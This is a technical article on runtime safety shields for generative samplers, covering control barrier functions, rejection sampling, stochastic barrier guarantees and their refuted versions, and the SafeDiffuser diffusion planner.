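# Runtime shields on generative sampling and what control theory can guarantee

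## Samplers, safe sets and the filters that correct them

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples, such as photographs, robot movements or text, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Most current models build each output through a long sequence of small random steps, using a procedure called a sampler. Some outputs are unacceptable, such as a planned path that runs through a wall or an image of a kind the operator forbids. Training can make these outputs rarer but seldom rules them out. A runtime shield is an extra mechanism that checks the sampler as it runs and corrects, blocks or replaces steps that lead toward an unacceptable output.

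Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, has long dealt with a similar problem. An aircraft or a walking robot may have a controller too complicated for anyone to verify, so engineers place a simpler safety layer behind it. Under stated assumptions, they can prove that this layer keeps the machine out of a forbidden region. Researchers now attach layers of this kind to generative models. How much of the guarantee still holds there depends on how the sampler works and how well anyone can describe the forbidden region.

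### Updating a draft and adding a token

Some generators turn random numbers into a finished image in a single pass, so a shield can only inspect the result. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) distinguishes these from generators that repeatedly update a whole draft and those that build an output piece by piece, both of which allow a shield to intervene during generation.

Diffusion models take the updating route. Their training adds random noise to real examples, little by little, until nothing recognisable is left, and fits a neural network that can help undo the damage. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, described this as a continuous random process that has an exact reverse. To run the reverse process, a sampler needs only the score: the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's probability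 density, which points to where that density rises fastest. The network learns to estimate the score. Generation then starts from pure noise and takes short steps of the form

xₖ₋₁ = xₖ + v(xₖ, tₖ) Δt + g(tₖ) √Δt ξₖ

The current state is xₖ, which for an image is the list of its pixel values. The index k counts down from K, where the state is pure noise, to 0, where it is the finished output. The drift v is the velocity that the sampler computes from the network, Δt is the step size, ξₖ is a list of standard Gaussian random numbers drawn anew at each step, and g(tₖ) sets the strength of the noise at time tₖ. Each step moves the state a short way along the drift, then adds random noise. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) writes the drift with a minus sign because its time variable runs from T down to 0; v here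 includes that sign.

Because the noise scales with the square root of the step length, it shrinks more slowly than the drift as steps get shorter. With a thousand steps of length 0.001, the drift moves a pixel by 0.001 times v in one step, and the noise moves it by roughly 0.03 times g. Over many steps the noise largely cancels while the drift adds up, so a picture emerges. Over a single step, though, the noise is usually larger, which makes it hard to guarantee safety step by step. The best-known diffusion sampler has the same structure. Its update is xᵢ₋₁ = (xᵢ + βᵢ s(xᵢ, i)) / √(1 − βᵢ) + √βᵢ zᵢ, where s is the estimated score, βᵢ is the noise variance and zᵢ is Gaussian. Song and colleagues show that this update is one way of dividing the continuous process into steps.

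Flow matching is the case g = 0. The network learns a velocity field that carries noise to data, and the sampler follows it without adding more noise. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) points out that all the randomness is then in the starting noise, so the starting point determines the output. Diffusion models also have a deterministic sampler. With an exact score and exact integration, the stochastic and deterministic versions have the same distribution at every moment but follow different trajectories, according to *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026). A shield acts on trajectories, so two samplers with the same output distribution may need quite different corrections.

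Language models generate text piece by piece, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They draw each token from a probability distribution that depends on the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole text is the product p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) ⋯. This process is also a trajectory, with the text so far as its state, but it is discrete. A shield cannot make a small correction to a token, because no token lies a tenth of the way from "yes" to "no". The sampler also cannot revise a token it has drawn, because that token becomes fixed context for the rest, whereas a diffusion sampler can revise every pixel until the last step. An operator can discard the text and start again, but only if nobody has read it and no program has acted on it.

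### The barrier condition

Proving anything about a forbidden region requires a formula for it. The formula is usually a function h that is positive at acceptable states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it, so the safe set is all x with h(x) ≥ 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) defines safety as forward invariance, which means that every trajectory that starts in the safe set stays in it.

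The mathematician Nagumo found the basic test in the 1940s. A set of this kind is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any point of the boundary, provided the gradient of h does not vanish there. As a recipe for a filter the test is crude, since it permits anything until the last instant. Control laws that act only on the boundary are discontinuous and may chatter, meaning that they switch rapidly back and forth. The opposite recipe, forbidding h to decrease anywhere, would stop the state from ever moving closer to the edge, even from far away. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, settled on a condition between the two. In its simplest form it reads

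dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

where the positive number α is the gain. The function h may fall, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks with the distance left. Solving the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt), which stays positive for ever if it starts positive. The version for discrete steps asks that h after the step be at least (1 − αΔt) times h before it. As long as αΔt is at most 1, a non-negative h can never turn negative. A function for which some available input always meets the condition is a barrier function.

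Now suppose that the sampler proposes a velocity v and a filter may add a correction u. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate ∇h · (v + u), so the condition becomes ∇h · (v + u) ≥ −αh. Call the shortfall s = −αh − ∇h · v. If s is zero or negative, the proposal already meets the condition and the best correction is none. If s is positive, the filter needs a u with ∇h · u ≥ s, and it should be as short as possible. Any u consists of a part along ∇h and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds length without changing ∇h · u, so it should be zero, and the part along ∇h should be just long enough. Hence

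u = max(0, −αh − ∇h · v) ∇h / |∇h|²

A shield that applies this rule is a barrier filter. Control engineers usually state the same problem as a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses this form with the same linear gain. The program needs a numerical solver only when there are several constraints or limits on u.

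For example, suppose a point in the plane must stay outside the unit disc, so h(x) = |x|² − 1 must stay nonnegative. At x = (1.2, 0), h is 0.44 and its gradient is (2.4, 0). The sampler's velocity is (−1, 0), directly toward the disc, which would make h fall at a rate of 2.4. With gain 1, the condition permits a rate of only 0.44, so the shortfall is 1.96. The filter divides this shortfall by |∇h|² = 5.76 and multiplies by the gradient to get a correction of about (0.82, 0), which slows the velocity to about (−0.18, 0).

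Without the filter, the point would hit the disc after 0.2 units of time. With the filter, and the same proposal repeated, h decays as 0.44 e^(−t), and the point is still about 1.08 from the centre after one unit of time. The filter would change a proposal of (−1, 0.5) to (−0.18, 0.5), keeping the sideways motion so that the point slides round the obstacle. A higher gain makes the filter act later. With a gain of 10, it would leave (−1, 0) unchanged at this distance and start slowing the point about 1.1 from the centre.

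This calculation treats time as continuous. A real step d changes h by ∇h · d plus a term in |d|², which the formula ignores. If the point must stay outside a disc, that term is positive, so the error is in the safe direction. If the point must stay inside a disc, with h(x) = 1 − |x|², the term is negative, and whenever the filter has to correct a step, h ends slightly below the value required by the discrete condition.

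### Shields and fallbacks

A shield is any runtime mechanism that checks a proposed step or output and corrects, blocks or replaces it. Examples include the barrier filter and a program that deletes finished images. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), which draws heavily on aviation, stresses that a shield does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers need not verify the shield again each time the controller changes.

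A fallback is a simple action, controller or output that is already known to be safe and that a shield can switch to. On F-16 jets, the automatic ground-collision system's fallback is to roll the wings level and pull up. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn and whose aircraft had then dropped into a dive. For a text generator, the fallback could be a fixed refusal. Simplex designs depend on this kind of switch for their whole guarantee.

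### What the classical theorem assumes

The central theorem in the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues states that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the barrier condition keeps the system in the safe set. It rests on five assumptions, and a simulated sampler meets some of them better than any aircraft does but barely meets others.

- Known dynamics. The designer must know how the state moves under each input. Real machines deviate from their models, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a significant deviation voids the guarantee. A sampler is its own model: the shield can compute the network's velocity before the step happens. It can even read the noise, since the computer draws it as a list of numbers, while nobody can measure a gust of wind in advance. The theorem itself covers motion without noise, however, and does not carry over unchanged to a sampler that jolts its state.

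- An observed state. The state of a sampler is an array in memory, and no sensor stands between it and the shield. Trouble starts when the safety rule concerns something other than that array. Many image generators run the sampler on a compressed code and decode it into a picture at the end. Gadginmath and colleagues note that a certificate for the code then holds for the picture only up to the decoder's error. In a conversation, the relevant state may include how upset the user is. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, name uncertainty about the state as one reason why their shield for such conversations carries no absolute formal guarantee.

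- A given and differentiable h. For a round obstacle h is one line of algebra, and its gradient is non-zero on the boundary, as the theorem requires. For "harmful image" nobody can write h down. The practical substitute is the score of a trained classifier, and the theorem then protects the set that the classifier accepts. The difference between the set where h is non-negative and the set of outputs that are in fact safe is the specification gap. No property of the filter can close it. The difficulty of turning social norms into checkable rules is the other reason that Ramnauth and colleagues give. With text there is the further snag that h has no derivative with respect to a token.

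- Enough control. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brake can save it. Hobbs and colleagues use this case to separate the constraint set, where nothing bad has happened so far, from the smaller safe set, where the controller can still prevent it. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study how limits on the actuators can leave the filter's quadratic program without any solution. A diffusion sampler largely escapes the problem. Its shield writes directly into the state, and from a safe state it can always cancel the whole step: standing still satisfies any number of fixed barrier conditions at once. What remains is a question of quality, since large corrections can leave an output that is safe and useless. A shield on text has far less control, because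 it can choose the next token but cannot move the earlier ones.

- A safe start. Here the diffusion sampler does badly. It starts from Gaussian noise, which Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, expect to violate the specification at first, and which Gadginmath and colleagues place almost certainly outside the safe set. How certain that is depends on the set. A standard Gaussian point in the plane starts outside the unit disc about 61 per cent of the time. But if the rule demands that each of 1,000 pixel values lie between 0 and 1, pure noise complies with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁷. Text generation usually has the easier start, because an empty answer contains nothing forbidden.

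If a sampler starts outside the safe set, h is negative and the barrier condition forces it to rise. Ames and colleagues count this pull back towards the set as a practical advantage, because noise and modelling errors can push a real machine out. But with the smallest permitted correction, h follows the same exponential curve, approaching zero from below without reaching it in finite time, and a sampler has a fixed number of steps. Any barrier filter for diffusion therefore has to change either the condition or the set.

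Invariance is the right notion for a robot, which has to be safe at every moment, but it is stricter than an image generator needs. The generator only has to be safe at step 0, because nobody sees the half-finished drafts. A shield that keeps every draft in the safe set may therefore distort outputs that would have ended up acceptable on their own.

### Discarding the unsafe outputs

Rejection sampling is a simple standard for judging how much distortion, if any, a shield must introduce. It lets the sampler finish, checks h on the output, and if the output is unsafe, discards it and draws again. It needs no gradients and no theorem about trajectories.

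Without a shield, the model produces output x with probability p(x), and a share P of its outputs is safe. The chance that the n-th try is the first safe one and yields x is (1 − P)ⁿ⁻¹ p(x). Summing over n gives each safe x the probability p(x)/P. This is the exact conditional distribution p*, the unshielded distribution restricted to the safe set and rescaled, so it keeps the relative odds of all safe outputs. The average number of tries is 1/P. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" a hundred times the probability of the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences pass the check, the ratio after rejection is still a hundred.

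No other safe distribution is as close to the original. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)), which is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. Let q be any distribution confined to the safe set. Wherever q is positive, p(x) = P p*(x), and so

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / (P p*(x)) ) = KL(q‖p*) − ln P

The term KL(q‖p*) is never negative and is zero only when q = p*. The minimum is therefore −ln P, and rejection sampling attains it. The same argument holds for continuous outputs, with integrals in place of sums.

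| Share of safe outputs P | Average tries 1/P | Least possible divergence −ln P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

As safe outputs become rarer, the divergence grows slowly but the number of tries rises steeply. Shields that steer can save computation in such cases, but they cannot get closer to the original model than rejection does, and usually they end up further away. In the disc example, suppose the unshielded outputs follow a standard Gaussian in the plane. Then P = e^(−1/2), about 0.61, and rejection needs 1.65 tries on average at a divergence of exactly 0.5. A shield that instead moves every unsafe output to the nearest point of the circle is equally safe and needs only one try, but its divergence is infinite because it puts 39 per cent of the outputs on a curve to which the original model gives probability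 zero.

Text generation has a similar problem. The obvious way to ban a word is to mask it, which means removing it from the list of candidates at every step and rescaling the rest. Kim and colleagues explain why masking misses the exact conditional distribution. If the banned word is "malaria", the exact distribution makes sentences about mosquitoes and rising risk less likely from the start, because many of them would have ended in the banned word. Masking leaves those openings as likely as before and forces them into some other ending. For example, suppose a model opens with A or B at equal odds, and A leads to the banned word nine times in ten while B never does. Rejection sampling, which gives the exact distribution, returns A in 9 per cent of cases, with a divergence of 0.60. Masking returns A in half of cases, with a divergence of 1.15.

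Better bookkeeping cannot remove this difficulty in general. Kim and colleagues prove that for some language models and some easily checked rules, no efficient token-by-token generator has the exact conditional distribution unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Their proof uses outputs that consist of a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, with a rule that accepts only correct solutions. An exact generator would give unsolvable puzzles zero probability as openings, so its probabilities would quickly reveal which puzzles have solutions, and no known efficient method can do that. Kim and colleagues instead train a second model to propose acceptable outputs more often, and they still reject the bad ones. This keeps the rule strict and reduces the number of tries, but gives up some exactness.

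Rejection comes too late if an agent has already acted, for example by sending an email. It also depends on an accurate check, since a classifier that mistakes an unsafe output for a safe one lets it through.

### Sure, almost-sure and probabilistic guarantees

"Guaranteed safe" can mean several things. A sure guarantee holds for every possible noise sequence. An almost-sure guarantee holds with probability one, so unsafe noise sequences may exist, but their total probability is zero. A probabilistic guarantee holds with at least a stated probability, such as 0.999.

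Rejection sampling with a correct check illustrates each kind of guarantee. Every output it returns is sure to be safe, but it is only almost sure to return one, because an endless run of unsafe draws is possible. If the operator stops after n tries, the procedure returns an output with probability 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the probability that a draw is safe. With P = 0.5 and ten tries, it returns nothing about once in a thousand requests. Using a fallback in those cases makes it sure to return an output.

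The strength of a probabilistic guarantee depends on its unit, such as a single step or a whole output, as much as on its number. If each of 1,000 steps may fail with probability 0.0001, adding up the failure probabilities, which is the standard bound, shows only that the whole output is safe with probability at least 0.9. If each output is safe with probability at least 0.999, a service that produces a million outputs a day could expect up to a thousand unsafe ones daily. For comparison, Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation requires protection against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours.

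The literature's wording can obscure these distinctions. A theorem in *SafeDiffuser* states that safety holds "with almost probability 1", which is not the standard almost-sure claim and does not specify a probability. Gadginmath and colleagues claim the strongest guarantee, safety for every realised noise sequence, which is possible because their filter receives each noise sample before computing the correction. A filter that uses only the state must compute its correction before the noise is known, and because Gaussian noise is unbounded, it cannot guarantee safety for every noise sequence.

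## What random noise does to a barrier guarantee

A filter that observes only the state cannot keep a sampler safe for every noise sequence, but it might still keep it safe with probability one. Clark and two others have shown that a theorem Clark had published, which gave such a guarantee for continuous time, is false. The theorem appeared in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020), which *Automatica* published in 2021. It stated that a system with Gaussian noise stays in the safe set forever, with probability one, if its controller satisfies a certain barrier condition. At least five later works relied on this result.

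### A condition on the average

As its steps get shorter, a sampler approaches a continuous noisy motion

dx = (v + u) dt + g dW

Here v is the drift, u the filter's correction, g the strength of the noise and W a Brownian motion, which is a continuous random path whose change over a time t is Gaussian with variance t. For noise that is equally strong in all directions, Clark's condition reads

∇h · (v + u) + ½ g² tr(∇²h) ≥ −h(x)

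where tr(∇²h) is the sum of the second derivatives of h along the axes. Without that term, this is the ordinary barrier condition with gain 1.

The extra term is the part of a step's effect on h that depends on the square of the step's length. This part is negligible in smooth motion, but for noise the square averages g²Δt in each coordinate, which is proportional to Δt, like the drift's contribution. Noise therefore changes h steadily on average where h is curved. If the safe set is the inside of the unit disc, with h = 1 − |x|², the second derivatives sum to −4 and noise alone lowers h at an average rate of 2g². If the safe set is the outside of the disc, with h = |x|² − 1, noise raises h at the same rate.

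The left-hand side is the average rate at which h changes, so the condition keeps h from falling too fast on average. It does not limit the fluctuations around that average.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with a simple Brownian motion. The example is a point on a line with no drift and no control, where g = 1 and h(x) = x, so the safe set is x ≥ 0. The slope of h is 1 and its curvature is zero, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ −x, which holds throughout the safe set. According to the theorem, the point should never become negative. But its position at time t is Gaussian with variance t, so it can be negative.

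If a standard Brownian motion starts at 1, the chance that it reaches 0 is about 0.32 within one unit of time and 0.92 within 100. Reflecting the rest of a path about 0 after it first reaches 0 gives an equally likely path, so half of the paths that reach 0 end below it. The chance of reaching 0 is therefore twice the chance of ending below it. For one unit of time, this gives 2 × 0.159.

A filter that obeys the condition can do worse than no control. Suppose the proposed drift heads for the boundary and the filter makes the smallest correction the condition allows. The point then follows dx = −x dt + dW, and the same reflection argument, after a change of time scale, gives a 0.58 chance of reaching 0 within one unit of time. In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (2022), a year before the refutation, Nishimura and Hoshino examined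 such a filter and observed that at the boundary it cancels the drift and leaves only the noise. They also noted that Clark's theorem contradicted *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021), in which Wang, Meng and colleagues analysed the same kind of barrier and obtained only a probability of staying safe for a limited time. With gain 1 and an h whose largest value is 1, that probability is at least h(x₀)e^(−T) over a time T. For a start at h = 0.5, it is at least 0.18 over one unit of time.

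### Where the proof went wrong

Clark's proof considers h only while it is below a small level θ. There the condition limits the average fall to at most θ per unit of time, because h is at most θ. Clark then constructs a comparison process U that starts at θ. While h is below θ, U drifts down at the rate θ and receives the same noise as h. U stays constant while h is above θ. Induction over the successive crossings of θ shows that h never drops below U. By a standard inequality, the chance that U falls below −ε before time t is at most θt/ε. Since θ can be arbitrarily small, that chance would have to be zero.

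The induction covers only the times that the crossings reach, and once Brownian motion touches θ, it crosses θ infinitely often within any interval starting at that moment, however short. For their example, So and colleagues prove that, almost surely, every crossing time after the start is the same instant. At any moment after the first touch, the point is below θ with probability one half, so it has crossed back by then with probability at least one half, however soon that moment comes. An event that depends only on the immediate future of a Brownian path has probability either 0 or 1, so the probability of crossing back immediately must be 1. The induction therefore takes infinitely many steps without advancing in time, and it proves nothing about what happens afterwards.

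Clark's safety proofs for systems with noisy sensors, and for systems where the control affects h only indirectly, rely on the same theorem, so they fail too.

### Barriers that grow at the edge

The same paper also gives a guarantee for reciprocal barriers, and this one holds. Engineers call h a zeroing barrier because it goes to zero at the boundary, while a reciprocal barrier, such as R = 1/h, goes to infinity there. The guarantee requires the average rate of change of R to stay below a(h), where a is some increasing function with a(0) = 0. Clark's proof used the same faulty induction, which So and colleagues could not repair, but they found a different proof. It uses local time, a measure of how long a path spends at a level, to account for all the crossings at once.

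If h is bounded on the safe set, so that a(h) never exceeds some number c, a shorter argument proves the same result. If we stop the process when R reaches a large number N, the average of R by time t is at most R(x₀) + ct. Since R is never negative, the chance that it has reached N is at most (R(x₀) + ct)/N. R would have to pass every N for the process to reach the boundary, so the chance of reaching it is zero.

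In terms of h, let μ be its average rate of change (the left-hand side of Clark's condition) and ρ = g|∇h| the strength of the noise in it. Because 1/h is curved, the average rate of change of R is −μ/h² + ρ²/h³, and the corrected condition is

μ ≥ ρ²/h − h² a(h)

Near the boundary, the old condition allowed h to fall on average, but the new one requires it to rise, at a rate that grows without limit as the state approaches the boundary. In the Brownian example, a point 0.01 from the boundary needs a push of about 100. Wang, Meng and colleagues compare the two cases in a system that drifts away from 0 and must stay below 1. As the state approaches 1, the required control stays close to −1 without noise but goes to minus infinity with it.

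Recent work on robots that must estimate their own state uses the versions of the guarantee that remain valid. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the corrected condition, and *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) builds on the reciprocal barrier.

However, a push that becomes infinite at the boundary is not always enough to keep h above zero. For pushes of the form μ/ρ² = γ/hᵖ, So and colleagues found a sharp threshold at p = 1. If p is below 1 and the noise does not die out, as with a push of 1/√h, h reaches zero with positive probability. If p is above 1 and γ is positive, h almost surely never reaches zero. If p is exactly 1, the same guarantee holds if and only if γ is at least ½.

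The distance of a Brownian motion from a fixed point illustrates this threshold. In d dimensions, that distance behaves like a noisy process with an outward push of (d − 1)/2 divided by the distance. On a line there is no push, and the motion hits the point. In the plane the coefficient is exactly ½, and the motion comes arbitrarily close to the point but never hits it.

We can calculate the chances exactly when p = 1 and ρ = 1. If a function F has slope h^(−2γ), then F(h) has no average drift under this process, so the chance that h, starting from 1, reaches a low level a before it reaches 10 is (F(10) − F(1))/(F(10) − F(a)). As a goes to zero, F(a) goes to minus infinity exactly when γ is at least ½.

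| Push | Chance of reaching 0.001 before 10 | Chance of reaching 0 before 10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1/(4h) | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 1/(2h) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/h | 0.0009 | 0 |

A push at the threshold is safe in theory, yet a quarter of its paths come within a thousandth of the edge.

Wang, Teter and colleagues (2025), in *Set Invariance with Probability One for Controlled Diffusion*, derive a suitable push in another way, by keeping only the paths of the uncontrolled process that never leave the safe set. This is rejection sampling applied to whole paths. The surviving paths follow the original motion with an added drift, equal to g² times the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of staying inside. For a Brownian motion that must stay between 0 and 1 forever, the added drift is π cot(πx), which is close to 1/x near 0 and so has twice the necessary coefficient. Their claim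 that the method finds every controller that keeps the set invariant with probability one is too strong, because by the threshold of So and colleagues, three quarters of this drift would also keep the process inside.

### Finite steps

All these pushes depend on continuous time, in which the push can grow as the state approaches the edge. A sampler computes its push once per step and then draws noise for the whole step. Suppose g = 1 and the push is 1/h. After a step of length Δt, the average position is h + Δt/h, and the noise has a standard deviation of √Δt. At h = √Δt, the average is only two standard deviations from the boundary, so the step has a 2.3 per cent chance of ending outside. Shorter steps don't change this probability, but they make the state come that close less often. Very near the edge, the push can overshoot. With Δt = 0.001 and h = 0.000001, it moves the state by 1,000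 units, far past the opposite side of any ordinary safe set.

A better formula for the push cannot remove the problem. In the standard discrete model, which *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses, the next state is a function of the present state and the control, plus Gaussian noise. A controller that uses only the present state can set the mean of the next state but cannot limit the size of the noise. If that mean lies m standard deviations inside a flat boundary, the probability of crossing the boundary in that step is the Gaussian tail probability beyond m, which is 0.0000317 for m = 4. Over 200 steps, each with this margin, the chance of at least one exit is 1 − (1 − 0.0000317)²⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

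A wider margin sharply reduces the chance of exit but leaves less of the allowed range usable. A margin of three standard deviations would give a 24 per cent chance of exit over the run, and a margin of five would give 0.006 per cent. If the 200 steps cover one unit of time with g = 1, the noise in one step has a standard deviation of 0.07. For a number that has to stay between 0 and 1, a margin of four standard deviations then takes up 0.28 at each end, and a margin of five takes up 0.35. The chance of exit also rises with the number of dimensions. If 1,000 pixel values each have a margin of four standard deviations to the nearer limit, the probability that at least one crosses during the run is 99.8 per cent.

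*Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) points to unbounded noise as the obstacle to keeping a system safe over an unlimited horizon. If the safe set is bounded and the noise is Gaussian with fixed strength in every direction, each step has at least some fixed positive probability of taking the state outside the set, whatever the controller does. The state therefore eventually leaves with probability one.

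This argument has two limits. Many samplers add no noise in their last step, so a correction at that step based on the state alone can guarantee that the output itself is in the safe set. The argument also does not apply to a filter that reads each noise sample before it acts.

### A bound that holds

For a controller that sees only the state, what remains is a probabilistic guarantee. The usual tool is a certificate B, a function of the state with three properties:

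- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any safe state x, the average of B after one step is at most B(x) + c.

Now freeze the process at the first unsafe state it reaches, so that it stays there. The average of B still grows by at most c per step, and after K steps it is at most B(x₀) + cK. In every run that has become unsafe by then, B is at least 1, and in all the others it is at least 0. The average of B is therefore at least the share of unsafe runs, and so

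P(unsafe within K steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cK

With B(x₀) = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and K = 200, the bound is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, so the process stays safe throughout with a probability of at least 97 per cent. The first term is the risk from the starting state, and the second is the risk added over the 200 steps. The bound rises to 0.11 after 1,000 steps and reaches 1 after 9,900, from which point it guarantees nothing.

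If c is zero, B is a supermartingale, a quantity whose average never rises, and the bound B(x₀) holds for an unlimited time. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2004) introduced such certificates for continuous and hybrid systems and showed how to compute them by convex optimisation when the system is polynomial. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces the allowance c for a limited horizon to Kushner's work of 1967 and to Steinhardt and Tedrake in 2012. If exit is certain in the long run, as it is from a bounded set with Gaussian noise, no certificate can have both c = 0 and B(x₀) below 1.

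The margin calculation above is a special case in which B is 0 at safe states and 1 at unsafe ones. With four standard deviations of margin, c is 0.0000317 and the bound for 200 steps is 0.00634, almost exactly the true value. Smoother certificates account for distance from the edge, but a careless choice makes the bound much too loose. One example is B = x² for a random walk that must stay between −1 and 1, with steps of variance 0.001. Each step raises the average of x² by 0.001, so a walk that starts at 0 leaves within 200 steps with a probability of at most 0.2. The true probability is about 0.05. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1 and gives no information.

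Letting the certificate depend on the time left closes most of this gap. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, proves that for a wide class of systems, if the true exit probability is strictly below a threshold for all permitted starting points, some polynomial certificate can prove it. The theorem requires a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary and noise in every direction. Xue tests the method on a Brownian motion between −1 and 1 over one unit of time, where x² fails. For starts within 0.1 of the centre, the true exit probability is at most 0.634. Polynomials of degree 4 can prove a bound of 0.8, and polynomials of degree 16 can prove 0.66.

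We cannot tell from the theorem in advance what degree a certificate will need. The computation also requires the drift to be a polynomial, and a neural network's drift usually is not. The number of coefficients also grows quickly with the size of the state. A degree-16 certificate for a single number and the time has 153 coefficients. For a state of 1,000 numbers, the size of a very small image, even a degree-4 certificate has about 42 billion.

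## SafeDiffuser: barrier constraints inside a diffusion planner

A diffusion planner produces a robot's whole future path at once, much as an image generator produces a whole picture. The sampler's state is a list of points that the robot should visit in order, and each denoising step moves all of them a little. SafeDiffuser adds a shield to Diffuser, an existing planner of this type, without retraining it. Xiao and colleagues published its theory in a 2023 preprint and in a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and they claim much more in the later theorems.

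### Two kinds of time

Planning time runs along the path. Point x₀ is where the robot is now, and x_k is where it should be k moves later. Denoising time runs from step N, when all the points are noise, down to step 0, when the path is finished. In the maze experiments, a path has 384 points and takes 256 denoising steps.

Roboticists usually apply a barrier condition along planning time, where it limits how fast the robot can approach an obstacle from one moment to the next. This requires a model of how the robot moves. SafeDiffuser instead applies the condition along denoising time, where it limits how far point 200 of the plan can move toward an obstacle from one draft to the next. Because the shield can set this movement freely, the condition needs no model of the robot, but it also doesn't limit how the robot gets from point 200 to point 201.

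The first draft is almost never safe. If each of 384 random points had a 5 per cent chance of landing in an obstacle, the chance that none did would be about three in a billion. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace ordinary invariance with finite-time diffusion invariance. A denoising process has this property if, from some step i onward, every draft, including the finished path, has h(x_k) ≥ 0 at every point. Since i may be 0, a process meets the definition even if only the finished path is safe.

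### Three versions of the condition

The robust version adds an offset γ to the barrier condition. If ν_k is the velocity of point k in denoising time after the correction, it requires

∇h(x_k) · ν_k ≥ −α (h(x_k) − γ)

With γ = 0, this is the ordinary condition, under which an unsafe point approaches the boundary without reaching it. A positive offset makes the point approach the level γ instead, so it crosses zero on the way. If a point starts at a negative value h_N and denoising lasts N units of time, the point ends up safe as long as

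γ ≥ −h_N / (e^(αN) − 1)

For example, suppose h starts at −3, the rate α is 0.3 and denoising lasts ten units, so the factor e^(αN) is about 20.1. Without an offset, h ends at −3/20.1, or −0.15, which is still inside the obstacle. The required offset is 3/19.1, or about 0.16. Halving the rate would raise it to 0.86. A large offset is restrictive, because the condition also keeps every point that starts above γ from falling below it.

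Inside an elliptical obstacle, the barrier function h is never less than −1, so one offset γ covers every possible start. Gaussian noise can violate a limit such as a roof height by any amount, so in that case γ has to be chosen after the starting noise is drawn.

The relaxed version subtracts a slack term w(j)s from the right-hand side. The filter chooses s and its correction together to minimize s² plus the squared size of the correction. The weight w(j) falls to zero before the end, after which the condition is strict. In the maze, w is 100 until the last ten steps. If the gradient of h has length 10, the optimal solution covers 99 per cent of any shortfall with slack, so the filter hardly acts before those ten steps.

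The time-varying version requires h(x_k) ≥ σ(j), where σ starts at or below the initial value of h and rises to 0 at the end. Every draft then meets its own requirement from the start, so the ordinary invariance argument applies without an offset. The schedule in the maze experiments does not quite satisfy the theorem, because its S-shaped curve ends at −0.0067 instead of 0 and so permits a slight violation. The 2025 paper reports a worst value of 0.003 for this version, but *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2026) reports −0.003 from a rerun.

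### From "almost probability 1" to a fixed bound

The 2023 preprint had no offset. Its proof showed that h approaches zero from below, then relied on random noise to push the point across the boundary. If the noise has a chance p of pushing a point near the boundary into the safe set at each step, the chance that the point enters within j steps is 1 − (1 − p)ʲ. Xiao and colleagues therefore concluded that the robust and relaxed versions were safe "with almost probability 1". The time-varying theorem did not need this qualification, even in the preprint.

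The argument gives no value for p and treats each point separately. With p = 0.1 and 50 steps, a single point jumps into the safe set with probability 0.995. If all 384 points needed to jump and did so independently, the whole path would be safe only 14 per cent of the time. The preprint's maze experiments ran 50 extra steps with the denoising time held at 0, but a sampler that adds no noise at time 0 cannot make any jumps there. The worst values of h in those experiments were slightly negative, around −0.0000003. That is a few times the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, and Xiao and colleagues suggested computation error as one possible cause.

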